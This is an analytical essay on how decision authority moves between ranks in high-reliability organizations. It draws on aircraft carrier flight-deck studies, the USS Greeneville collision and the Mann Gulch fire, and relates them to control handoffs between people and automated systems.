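# Migrating decision authority in high-reliability teams and what it implies for handing control between people and AI

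## What it means for decision authority to migrate

Authority migrates when the right to decide shifts temporarily to the person or system with the most relevant knowledge, regardless of rank. The idea comes from research on organizations that run dangerous operations but seldom have serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. These organizations are usually hierarchical, but when something unusual happens, or events move too fast for decisions to go through the ranks, a junior person who understands the problem may direct people of higher rank. Afterwards the hierarchy resumes. Comparable transfers now take place between pilots and autopilots, drivers and cars, and programmers and software agents. Comparing these with transfers between people is useful only if the comparison specifies what moves, because "authority" covers several things that can move separately.

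### High-reliability organizations

The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. The Berkeley group looked for organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not. Roberts names the first three in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. At a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, managers from all three found that they faced much the same challenges. The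 researchers then did intensive case studies, because questionnaires and formal interviews are of little use to a researcher who doesn't already know the basics of what is going on.

A high-reliability organization, or HRO, is one that runs hazardous, fast, complex operations and must avoid serious failure to be allowed to continue. Rochlin spelled this out in 1993 in six criteria, which Roberts lists:

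1. The organization has to keep reliability or safety high if it is to go on operating at all.
2. It also has to keep up its capability, performance and service, because the public or the market expects them.
3. Errors have such large consequences that it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity.
4. It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will leave no chance of a second trial.
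5. Its technology and surroundings are so complex that it must manage its work in real time, with enough slack to respond to events that it can foresee only in outline.
6. If its safety or its service slips, outsiders will notice and criticize almost at once, and will judge it to have failed.

These six criteria describe the demands on an organization more than its accident record, so Roberts also uses the label "reliability seeking". A town waterworks would arguably meet all six, and researchers still disagree over the definition.

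### Five habits, and how the fifth changed its name

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits. They argued that these habits together produce "collective mindfulness", a detailed shared awareness of what is happening combined with the ability to act on it. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich lists the five under their original names in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018).

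- *Preoccupation with failure.* People treat every lapse and near miss as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. One engineer received champagne for owning up to a costly error, according to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper.
- *Reluctance to simplify interpretations.* The organization keeps people with different training around, so that any odd event gets more than one explanation, and it holds frequent adversarial reviews.
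- *Sensitivity to operations.* At all times a small group keeps a close picture of what the system is doing and checks whether known inputs explain it.
- *Commitment to resilience.* Teams practice improvising, and practice forming quickly around a new problem. They expect errors and try to make sure that no error disables the organization.
- *Under-specification of structures.* The organization leaves partly open who will handle a given problem. Reports of an anomaly spread widely instead of following a fixed path, in the hope that somebody with the right knowledge will see them, and each team member may make decisions that fall within their own expertise.

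Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) explain in their business book *Managing the Unexpected* that the first three habits serve mainly to anticipate trouble and the last two to contain it. They call the fifth habit "deference to expertise". The older name describes a gap in the organization chart, while this one describes the norm that fills it: during a live problem, authority goes to the people with relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* had already reported from research on carriers that even people at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

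The new name is easier to remember, but it leaves out part of the idea. Dietterich's description of the fifth habit also includes a right for anyone to halt operations, and a management that is "completely available at all times" even though it has delegated power. Neither has much to do with deferring to an expert, since people don't need expertise to call a halt, and available managers can step back in to make decisions. Roberts keeps the second point in another form by confining migration to emergencies and high-tempo operations and leaving routine decisions to the hierarchy. Tempo here means how fast events arrive compared with how fast a chain of command can respond.

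### Four things that look like migration

In a hypothetical waterworks, a shift supervisor and a junior technician work at night, and the supervisor has the right to decide how the plant operates. One night the pressure in the main pipe starts to swing up and down. The technician rebuilt the pressure valve last month and recognizes the pattern from the test bench, so the supervisor tells him to take over. For twenty minutes he decides whether to close the valve, start the spare pump or cut off part of the town, and she carries out what he asks. When the pressure steadies, she runs the shift again. Decision authority migrated in the sense that the right to decide passed to the person who knew this valve and then returned to the supervisor.

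Now suppose that the plant's manual lets the technician decide, on every shift, when to rinse the filters. This is standing delegation. Authority doesn't migrate during the night, because the plant assigned all decisions of this kind in advance, and the technician would still decide even if the supervisor knew more about filters that night. Roberts lists one such practice, management by exception, separately from deference to expertise. In management by exception, managers leave operational decisions to people close to the work, watch, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

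Giving advice does not transfer decision authority. When the technician says that he would start the spare pump, the supervisor still decides whether to start it, even if the technician is the only person in the building who understands the valve.

If the technician orders the spare pump on and the supervisor cancels the order, the supervisor has overridden the technician. An override replaces one decision with another but doesn't settle who makes the next one. The supervisor must be entitled to override the technician but doesn't need to know more than he does, so an override can take a decision away from an expert as easily as it can give one to an expert.

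Finally, migration differs from stop authority, which is the right to halt an operation without the right to direct what happens instead. Anyone, including the cleaner, may press the red button that stops the pump. If the cleaner sees smoke and presses it, the supervisor then decides how to deal with the town's loss of water. Stop authority is easy to confuse with migration because HROs tend to grant both to junior people. But the technician may direct the repair because he knows the valve, and the cleaner needs no such knowledge to stop the pump. A stop makes people safe only if the stopped state is safe, as it is for a lathe but not for an aircraft in flight.

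### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognized right to make or overturn a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and an adviser whose proposals are always accepted may hold it.

The difference comes from information. In this account, a superior and a subordinate each may or may not learn what the available options are worth. If the superior learns, she picks the option she prefers, whatever he has proposed. If she does not, she usually does best to approve his proposal, since anything she picked without that information might be worse. She still has the right to refuse, but no good reason to use it. This holds only if his aims are close enough to hers.

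Suppose every pump change at the waterworks needs the supervisor's signature. On a quiet night she reads the gauges herself, asks questions and turns down some requests. On a night with four alarms she signs whatever the technician puts in front of her. The rules haven't changed, so she still has formal authority, but real authority has moved to the technician. Formal authority can also move without real authority. If management rewrote the manual to let the technician decide on pump changes, but he knew little about pumps, he would keep phoning the supervisor and doing what she suggested.

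Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that shift real authority downward while formal authority stays at the top. A superior with too many subordinates cannot look into each proposal. When several superiors share the benefits of oversight, each may leave the checking to the others. The less time there is before a decision loses its value, the less thoroughly the superior investigates, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking.

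That last result complicates the HRO research. Roberts describes decisions migrating to experts when tempo is high, but for Aghion and Tirole that is also when superiors approve proposals they have not examined. The two would look the same to someone watching the waterworks, because in both the technician proposes an action and the plant carries it out. They differ in whether the supervisor deliberately deferred to someone she had reason to think knew more, and whether she could still have done otherwise.

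Approval records do not show which of the two took place. One could count how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but Aghion and Tirole point out that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A low count is also ambiguous because some superiors deliberately leave small matters alone to encourage initiative, and save their interventions for large ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping. A supervisor who approves everything may be overloaded, or may have decided that these matters are too small to intervene in.

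### Handoffs and controllability

Suppose the waterworks now installs an automatic controller that sets the pump speed. A handoff is a transfer of control between a person and a machine, in either direction. One happens when the supervisor switches the controller on, and another when it switches itself off. Some handoffs are also migrations of authority, as when she turns the controller on because it tracks rapid pressure swings better than she can. Others have nothing to do with expertise. If the controller shuts down because its pressure sensor has failed, control passes to the supervisor only because she is there, possibly when she knows least about what the pumps have been doing for the past hour.

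Controllability is the degree to which people can notice what a system is doing, correct it or stop it, and have the correction hold. Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. The controller's screen may show only a green light, so the supervisor never learns that the pumps are running too fast. She may notice and lower the speed, but the controller restores its own setting ten minutes later. Or she may be able to cut the power but not work the pumps by hand, which leaves her with little more than stop authority. She has full formal authority over the plant in all three cases. Controllability depends on the people as much as on the machine. The same controller is less controllable when its supervisor has not run the pumps manually for two years.

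How difficult a decision is to reverse also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate case, which they call contingent delegation, where the subordinate starts work without asking and the superior reviews it later. She can stop the work, but does so only when the loss from leaving it alone is greater than the loss from reversing it. Their examples include impeaching a president. If switching to the spare pump takes a minute and switching back means forty minutes of flushing pipes, the supervisor will let a mediocre choice stand and undo only a bad one. If reversal is difficult enough, she will undo nothing, even though she still has the right to. For safety purposes, taking back control therefore means regaining authority early enough to change the outcome.

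### What to ask of a transfer

Five questions bring out how one transfer differs from another.

1. *What moved?* It may have been the formal right to decide, real control, or only a right to stop. An organization can announce that people keep the final say and be correct about the first while the second has gone elsewhere.

2. *Who triggered the move?* A passage that Weick and Sutcliffe quote about carriers has decisions travelling "in search of a person who has specific knowledge of the event". Somebody nevertheless has to start the movement. The supervisor can offer, the technician can ask or simply act, a rule can prescribe the transfer, or a machine can drop out. The Field Guide adds that the habit works only where people of lower status can speak and act on what they notice without waiting for permission.

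3. *How did the parties recognize expertise?* Experience is a poor guide, Weick and Sutcliffe warn, since people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. Reputation has its own danger. When a planned burn in New Mexico escaped in May 2000, a celebrated firefighter took charge, and they raise the possibility, which they call remote, that others watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would catch anything amiss. Nine or ten hours earlier a dispatcher had made the opposite mistake, holding back a request for a fresh crew until his own supervisor came in at seven.

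4. *Did the parties share a goal?* None of the five habits deals with an expert who wants something else. The supervisor and the technician both want clean water at steady pressure, so she can yield to his knowledge without worrying about his motives. If he were on a bonus for keeping the old valve in service, his knowledge would be just as good and her reason for deferring to it much weaker.

5. *How did authority return?* Somebody has to declare the problem over, and the person who takes control back has to know enough about the last twenty minutes to use it. At the waterworks the supervisor was standing next to the technician the whole time, working the valves on his instructions. A supervisor who had gone to bed would have had the same right to resume command and would have needed the technician to tell her what she was resuming.

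## Aircraft carrier flight decks

Much of what researchers believe about migrating authority comes from studies of a few ships. In the mid-1980s, the Berkeley group went to sea with the US Navy to watch crews launch and land aircraft. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is an early, detailed report of that work. The researchers found that the ships often ran on a constant series of formal orders, as they had expected, but that flight operations did not.

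### The ships and the fieldwork

A carrier launches aircraft with catapults and stops landing aircraft with cables, called arresting gear, that catch a hook under the tail. One senior officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side and is wet with salt water and oil. Aircraft take off and land on it at the same time, at half the usual interval. The officer described the crew as twenty-year-olds, "half of whom have never seen an airplane close-up".

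The team followed two nuclear-powered carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of the Theodore Roosevelt. The team talked with people of every rank and tried some of the work themselves. While practicing on the model that officers use to plan where to position aircraft, one member jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

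The researchers were puzzled that the Navy does well without the things that seem to make other dangerous operations reliable. Air traffic control and the electricity grid, which they were studying at the same time, depend on long experience and stable teams. On a carrier, nearly the whole crew changes every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. No one aboard knows the whole job. When the Navy tried to introduce a new computer system on the Carl Vinson, the system needed an almost complete description of how the ship worked, which nobody could have supplied without a special effort. Because knowledge is spread so widely, a captain who insisted on making every decision would make most of them without knowing enough.

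The article is not neutral. The Navy gave the researchers access, and they published in the *Naval War College Review*. They call the Navy "our gracious host" and use their findings to argue against cuts in time at sea. They also describe their exposure as limited and their conclusions as preliminary, but later summaries often omit these caveats.

### Stopping the deck and planning the day

Events on the flight deck can happen too fast for appeals up the chain of command. So even the lowest-ranked sailor there has "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flight operations immediately when circumstances call for it, without first asking a superior. Superiors may later review or criticize his judgment, but they do not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

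The authority to halt the flight deck is a power to stop operations, not a migration of decision authority, so the Navy can trust a newcomer with it. The duty to use it probably matters more than the right. A nineteen-year-old with only the right would have to wonder whether it was his place to halt the whole deck, but if it is his duty, he has to explain why he kept quiet.

Halting the deck endangers aircraft that are already in the air and burning fuel, but the risk is tolerable because they have somewhere else to go. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that carriers have many ways to delay or divert aircraft, particularly in peacetime, when the Berkeley group did its studies. In wartime, or far from any other runway, a halt would be much more dangerous, and a sailor might reasonably hesitate longer before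 calling one. Rochlin and colleagues give no count of halts, so it is hard to know how often sailors used this power even in peacetime.

The next day's flying plan is made more slowly. It has to balance the mission against training, maintenance, weapons loading and moving aircraft on deck, so people from many units negotiate it in person and by phone. A direct order settles the matter only when they reach an impasse, which is rare. Each officer resists demands that would compromise his own unit's safety or future performance, and presses the other units for as much support as he can get. Formal authority does not move, but senior officers rarely use it. It is less clear whether real authority then goes to the person who knows most or to the best negotiator, because the article's evidence fits either.

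### One landing

The crew have to identify each incoming aircraft because its speed and weight determine how hard the arresting gear should brake. Four engines in different compartments control the gear, and a different team sets each one by hand. If a team sets its engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out of the tail. If the team sets it for too light an aircraft, the plane can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

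Crew members repeat the settings in two places, the control tower and the platform of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot in from the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship may monitor the same communications net. The talk sounds like chatter to an outsider. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that experienced people only half listen, waiting for something that doesn't fit, and react almost at once when they hear it.

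The Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, with researchers aboard. At four settings per landing, that is about a million settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. On the newer Carl Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings. Experienced deck officers and chiefs guessed that there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, the researchers estimated an error rate of about one in a million.

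At that rate, a ship that makes a million settings has more than a one-in-three chance of a clean record by luck alone. So the Enterprise's record is impressive but does not set it apart from the rest of the fleet. A more serious problem is that the Navy doesn't document errors that somebody corrects in time. The researchers credit the clean record to the many listeners and their familiarity with each other's jobs. But without knowing how many errors the listeners caught, one cannot tell whether they prevented many accidents or the teams rarely made mistakes.

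Separate teams also guard against only some errors. If the tower announces the wrong weight, all four teams will set it. The researchers acknowledge this and say it is why the tower has further checks of its own.

Very little authority moves during a landing. Many of the crew can notice a mistake, and a listener who hears the wrong aircraft weight speaks up, but the same teams continue to set the arresting-gear engines. However, on a ship where a dozen people already follow each other's work, the crew can hand a decision to someone else without first explaining the situation.

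### Routine, high tempo and emergency

One officer on an admiral's staff described the ship's various ways of working as "overlays" on the formal organization, which come into effect according to the task. Many officers changed roles numerous times in a single active day. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), sorted the overlays into three patterns:

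- *Routine.* Rank and standard procedures govern. Information goes up and orders come down.
- *High tempo.* When many aircraft are moving at once, authority follows skill. Officers defer to people who know the task better, often senior enlisted specialists, and everyone coordinates by talking.
- *Emergency.* For dangers that the organization has foreseen, people take up roles that it assigned and rehearsed in advance.

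In La Porte and Consolini's account, authority moves freely mainly during high-tempo operations. When fire breaks out on a carrier, the crew go to stations they have drilled for instead of looking for whoever knows most about fires. Expertise was taken into account months earlier, when roles were assigned, so the arrangement is closer to standing delegation than to migration. Later summaries tend to lose this emergency pattern. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review for healthcare, lists it as a key trait of these organizations that experts receive decision-making responsibility during emergencies whatever their rank. Roberts's own list of findings groups emergencies with high tempo.

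The Navy scripts these responses because searching for the right expert takes time and can pick the wrong person, and there is no time during a fire to correct the choice. However, a script covers only the emergencies someone thought of. For the rest, the Navy relies on people who know more than one job. Most officers on a carrier, and a fair number of senior enlisted men, could carry out several tasks besides their own if they had to.

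*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, by Roberts, Suzanne Stout and Jennifer Halpern, draws on observations aboard two nuclear carriers to identify influences that move a decision from one level to another. Some belong to the task: its technical complexity, how much it depends on other people's work, and whether a rare failure would be catastrophic. Others belong to the people deciding, above all how accountable they are and how much the matter stands out to them. These influences could easily conflict. Technical complexity favors the specialist who knows the equipment, but the prospect of catastrophe gives a superior who will answer for the result a reason to keep the decision, even when the superior understands less. A carrier's crew may therefore pass some decisions down and others up on the same afternoon.

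*HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003), a short article for anesthetists, summarizes the same work more simply, saying that decisions migrate down "to the lowest level consistent with decision implementation". It also endorses a management model by Carolyn Libuser in which decisions go to the person with the most expertise. These rules differ, because the lowest-ranked person able to carry out a decision may not be the person who knows most about it. On a flight deck they are often the same person, because the people closest to the equipment work with it all day. An organization that copies the carrier but where they are different people would have to choose between the two rules.

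### What the arrangement rested on

Rochlin and colleagues write that formal rank and hierarchy "are the lubricant that makes the informal processes work". Rank on a ship is stable and known rules govern promotion, so a chief can tell a lieutenant where to put an aircraft without threatening the lieutenant's position. Stable rank also makes it easy for authority to return after a busy spell, since everyone knows who is then in charge.

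Officers of the same rank compete for ratings, but they also all gain or suffer depending on how well the unit performs. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague, behavior they thought common in civilian organizations. So an officer who defers to an expert has little reason to doubt the expert's motives.

Constant turnover also helps. Because somebody is always new, the ship works as "one gigantic school", where all but the most junior people are teaching and learning at the same time. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often have long service in one trade and move between similar ships. Young officers have to learn the details of the work from the chiefs they command, so they learn early in their careers that the person with the higher rank may know less. People who rotate through several jobs can also tell when someone else is doing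 one of them badly.

Juniors must still use their discretion within written rules. The manuals, which the researchers call "the book of historical errors", forbid actions that have gone wrong before but give little guidance on the best thing to do.

Finally, relatively junior officers nominally make crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, where the crew directs the ship's fighting, but senior officers oversee them even in calm periods. A number of others are "just watching", there or from elsewhere on the ship. An officer who has been watching for an hour can take back control without the briefing most superiors would need. The watching also makes it hard to tell who really has authority, because a lieutenant may be deciding freely or may be choosing what he thinks the commander behind him would choose.

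### A shortened workup and a submarine collision

Before each deployment, a carrier's crew goes through a workup, a long period of practice that starts with single aircraft and builds to increasingly dense traffic. On one ship that Rochlin and colleagues followed, the workup was two weeks shorter than usual to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They succeeded, helped by referees who adjusted the evaluation, but the researchers report that the risks were visibly higher and that officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance. The judgment about risk rests on what experienced observers saw, without any count of near misses.

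In a note to the same passage, they mention that the Enterprise had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an exercise that combined two usually held separately. This was a serious accident for a ship with a spotless record of arrested landings. Landing aircraft and steering the ship are different jobs, and the navigation bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck. Roberts thought something like the sailor's right to call a halt would be useful on the bridge too.

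Roberts later used a submarine accident as an example of what happens when junior crew members do not speak up. On February 9, 2001, the USS Greeneville was demonstrating maneuvers to sixteen civilian guests off Oahu, Hawaii, when it struck the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing and training ship, while surfacing. The ship sank within minutes, and nine people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the afternoon from testimony and recorded data.

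According to the NTSB's *Marine Accident Brief*, the submarine was running late. An officer of the deck normally directs its movements unless the captain takes over. For steep dives and climbs like those planned that day, a captain usually sets limits and lets that officer choose within them. This captain stood behind the officer and dictated each course, speed and depth, and the officer repeated the orders to the helm. One crew member called the officer "a mouthpiece". The captain then gave the officer five minutes to prepare to rise to periscope depth, although his standing orders required at least eight. The officer thought this unusual. He skipped the briefing at which key people were supposed to compare what they knew about nearby ships.

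The fire control technician probably had the best information in the room. He had spent twelve years using sonar bearings to work out where other ships were and which way they were heading. Less than a minute before the submarine reached periscope depth, he changed his estimate of the Ehime Maru's distance from 16,000 yards to 4,000 and now had it coming toward the submarine. The true distance was about 2,500 yards. The standing orders required him to report any ship at 4,000 yards or less, but he didn't. He later said he had been rushing to update everything and hadn't noticed the figure.

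The captain then searched through the periscope and missed the ship. The technician knew his own ranges were wrong more than half the time, and he was reassured when the captain saw nothing. He testified that he increased his range estimate for the Ehime Maru to 9,000 yards because the captain had seen nothing close, although according to the data he made the change after the collision. The captain ordered an emergency dive and then an emergency surfacing, during which the submarine struck the ship.

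The captain of the Greeneville never formally took over the direction of the submarine, but real authority had moved up to him while the officer of the deck kept the title. Each assumed that the other had a clear picture of nearby traffic. The captain was confident that the officer had kept track of it, and the officer thought the captain could judge the situation much faster than he could. Asked why he had skipped the briefing, the officer pointed out that the captain, the second in command, other department heads and the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force were all present. Senior people are also present on a carrier, but they watch juniors make the decisions, whereas on the Greeneville the crew's most senior officer was making them and most of the people watching him trusted him.

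According to Roberts, decisions failed to migrate downward because the sonar operator and the technician did not question their captain, though their job descriptions required it. *Lessons learned from non-medical industries* adds that the crew never moved from a rigid hierarchy to a more flexible structure, and that the captain himself created the hurry. The NTSB puts less weight on rank in its official finding, *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel*. It blames "inadequate interaction and communication" among the captain, the officer of the deck, the technician and the sonar supervisor, along with the captain's decision to surface in that way.

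The official wording fits the afternoon better. People did speak up, though not about the right thing. An off-duty sonar operator thought a ship was closing in and told his supervisor, the technician and the second in command, who checked. The operator then concluded that the submarine's own speed had produced the pattern that worried him. The technician only needed to say one number aloud, not take over any decision. His silence was closer to a lapse in the flight-deck sailor's duty to call a halt than to a failure of authority to migrate, and speaking up would have taken much less courage than directing a captain.

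Roberts also writes that the Greeneville's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". The record suggests a slower decline. The squadron supervising the submarine had not given it a formal tactical examination since 1998. Senior officers who visited found a clean boat and a happy crew. On the day of the collision, people other than those assigned stood nine of the thirteen watches. The technician stopped keeping the paper plot of nearby ships because guests were blocking it, and he said he had never kept it on earlier cruises with visitors in the control room.

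### The dispute with normal accident theory

The carrier studies were partly an answer to Perrow. He traced unavoidable accidents to interactive complexity, where parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where a failure spreads before anyone can step in. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on healthcare investigations, notes that these properties also determine whether an organization can decentralize control.

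Perrow argued that complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling calls for a quick, prescribed response under central command. A system with both properties needs both arrangements at once, and Perrow thought that no organization could supply them. La Porte and Consolini's three patterns offer a good answer, because the same crew can work by rank in the morning and by skill in the afternoon, as long as somebody notices when to switch.

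Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan also distrusted redundancy, because extra safeguards make a system harder to understand and can encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Managers launched it in cold weather partly because a second seal backed up the first, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. The Greeneville's officer of the deck similarly dropped a check because so many senior people were standing nearby. Carrier researchers answer this objection less well than any other, because nobody recorded what all those listeners caught.

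Evidence of accidents and near misses has not settled the dispute between normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. Sagan collected alarming near misses with nuclear weapons, but one can read them as proof of luck or as proof that the safeguards held. Leveson and colleagues object that neither camp has a method for choosing between these readings, and they think both misjudge coupling. Perrow classed whole industries as tightly coupled, including some with very low accident rates, such as commercial aviation, and the Berkeley group accepted his classifications without checking them. In their view, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime also had slack. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) conclude in *Beyond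 Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

The argument that carriers have slack is about half right. It is convincing about the decision to halt operations, because aircraft can wait or go elsewhere. It is less convincing about the landing itself, because once the hook has caught a cable, nobody has time to correct a wrong setting. Coupling on a carrier can change within seconds, so neither "tight" nor "loose" describes the whole ship. The Berkeley researchers could also reply that keeping slack available is part of what a reliable organization does. But then some of the credit belongs to whoever planned the spare runways, and less to the culture on deck.

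Leveson and colleagues are less fair when they describe high-reliability researchers as seeing bureaucratic rules as a threat to expertise, and as asserting that the right attitudes and behavior let an organization avoid system accidents. The 1987 article claims much less. It treats written procedures as necessary and opens by granting that the idea of normal accidents appears "as well grounded in experience as in theory". Its aim was to find out why a few organizations seemed to be doing better than the theory would suggest.

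The more serious weakness is case selection. Roberts concedes that most of this work still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organizations that look reliable and then ask what they have in common. If unreliable organizations also train constantly and listen to junior staff, those habits don't explain the difference in reliability. The Berkeley group also knew little of the organizations' histories and may have missed practices that had outlived their purpose. Roberts illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an artillery crew in which one man always stood aside with his arm out and fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a First World War veteran recognized the pose as that of a man holding the horses. Roberts also allows that, because the group studied only flight operations, it may have solved the wrong problem precisely, and the Enterprise's grounding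 gives that concern some support.

Rochlin's six criteria help with part of this problem. They don't depend on a ship's accident record, so a ship can have an accident and still qualify as a high-reliability organization, and the accident can count as evidence against the theory. Roberts's remark about the Greeneville removes this benefit, because if a submarine stops being a high-reliability organization in the hours before it hits something, no collision can count against the claim that such organizations are safe.

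The research lacked a comparison with crews that did the same work under a different system of authority. Rochlin and colleagues came close to proposing one. The Soviet Navy, which had a more rigid structure than the American one and did far less training on board, was then fitting out large carriers. They predicted that it would need several workups of two or three years each to approach Western rates of flying, and that some of its people would probably die along the way. Even that comparison would not have clearly isolated the effect of authority, because Soviet crews would have been new to large carriers as well as more tightly commanded, and either could have caused the deaths.

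## Wildland fire crews

On the Greeneville, a technician had the most important information and did not report it. At the Mann Gulch fire in Montana, authority did not need to migrate, because the foreman had both the best idea and the highest rank. He shouted his idea to everyone near him, but his crew had only seconds to work out that he was right. Nobody joined him, and thirteen men died.

### Mann Gulch, August 5, 1949

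Smokejumpers are firefighters who parachute to remote fires while the fires are still small. Fifteen of them landed in Mann Gulch, a valley that narrows toward the Missouri River, between 3:50 and 4:10 p.m. It was 97°F in nearby Helena. The fire was burning along the ridge on the south side of the valley. Their radio smashed on landing because its parachute failed to open. Still, nobody was alarmed. They took it for a "10:00 fire", the smokejumpers' term for a fire they could surround by ten the next morning.

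The foreman, Wagner Dodge, heard shouting near the fire and went to see who it was. He had his second in command, William Hellman, lead the crew along the north side toward the river, where they could attack the fire from upwind. Dodge found James Harrison, a local fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. The two ate a quick meal and caught up with the crew at about 5:40. Robert Sallee, who survived, thought he heard Dodge call the thicket around them a death trap. But Sallee and another survivor, Walter Rumsey, said the crew was not worried about safety.

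Five minutes later they saw fire ahead. Burning debris had crossed the valley and started new fires between them and the river. The Forest Service scientist Richard Rothermel later estimated what happened next, including the times below, from survivors' testimony, distances on the ground and models of how fire spreads (*Mann Gulch Fire*, 1993).

| Time | The crew | The main fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 | Dodge turns the crew around, and they head back up the valley | 150 to 200 yards away |
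| 5:53 | After 450 yards, Dodge tells them to drop their heavy tools | 75 to 100 yards behind |
| 5:55 | After another 240 yards, Dodge lights a fire in the grass and calls the men into the burned area | 50 yards behind |
| 5:55:30 | Dodge is lying in the ashes | Reaches the area he has burned |
| 5:56 | The slowest men have run about 100 yards past Dodge | Catches them |
| 5:57 | Four faster men have run about 375 yards past Dodge | Catches them |
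| 6:10 | Dodge sits up | Has passed, leaving small pockets burning |

The crew moved faster at each stage, but the fire sped up more. The men covered about 170 feet a minute at first and about 400 at the end, uphill over loose rock. The fire went from about 120 feet a minute in dense timber to between 600 and 750 in open grass. The men had retreated up the valley, out of the trees and into dry grass, where the wind could spread the fire much faster.

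The clock times are less certain than the table makes them look. Rothermel calls them reconstructed estimates and takes the end of the sequence from Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56. Another recovered watch read 5:42. In 1951, a member of the official inquiry persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and a ranger to change their testimony about the timing. The whole sequence may therefore have happened earlier. The intervals between events matter more here than the exact times, and they depend mainly on distances and the speed of the fire.

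Dodge burned off the grass so that the main fire would have no fuel where he lay. In his account, which Wildfire Today reproduces, gusts of hot air almost lifted him from the ground, but his clothes were not scorched. Sallee and Rumsey ran straight up the slope beside his fire and escaped through a crack in the rock at the top. Hellman ran up the other side, between the two fires. He got over the ridge but died of his burns the next day.

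### Why nobody joined Dodge

The best-known explanation of what happened at Mann Gulch is in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993). Weick reanalyzed the evidence Norman Maclean had gathered for the book *Young Men and Fire* and did no fieldwork of his own. Weick argues that the crew lost its understanding of the fire and its system of roles together, and that each loss made the other worse.

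The men's understanding of the fire depended partly on watching each other. Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat, and one smokejumper, David Navon, was taking photographs. The others concluded that the fire could not be very serious, even though they sensed that it was. Then Dodge turned them away from the river, where they had expected to be safe, for a reason that, according to Weick, only he had seen. Soon afterwards he told them to throw away their firefighting tools and lit a fire in what looked like their only way out.

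The roles had started to fail earlier. A foreman normally walked at the front, choosing the route and giving orders, while the second in command walked at the back, repeating the orders and checking that everyone understood them. When Dodge, the foreman, went to investigate the shouting, Hellman, his second in command, moved to the front and nobody took his place at the back. The line stretched out, and Navon tried to take the lead. At the escape fire, someone shouted "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" Rothermel names nobody, but Weick attributes this to Hellman, which would mean that the man responsible for passing on Dodge's orders told the crew to ignore the most important one.

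Another, simpler explanation is that the crew had probably never heard of an escape fire. There is no evidence that Dodge had either, and most of his experience was in timber, where the method doesn't work. His rank entitled him to give the order, but it gave the men no reason to think that lying down in front of a fire would save them. They already understood running, so even a close-knit crew might have run.

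Weick also makes the refusal sound more uniform than it was when he writes that fifteen people rejected Dodge's order. The four fastest men were probably already ahead of Dodge, and Rothermel calculated that if they had stopped to watch him, they would then have had to run 375 yards uphill in about two minutes. Sallee and Rumsey thought Dodge had lit his fire to shield them from the main one, so they ran up along its edge. They trusted Dodge's judgment but misunderstood his plan, which is hard to reconcile with Weick's claim that the crew heard the order as the ravings of a man who had "gone nuts".

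In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick suggests that a small group might be more resilient if its members practice improvising, can run everyone's role in their heads, are not too sure that they understand what is happening, trust one another, and report honestly. As evidence of the value of a partner, he notes that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together and lived. But Rothermel records that a third jumper went up the slope with them, did not go through the crack, and died at the foot of the rock. Dodge survived alone. The suggestions are sensible, but three survivors are too few to test them.

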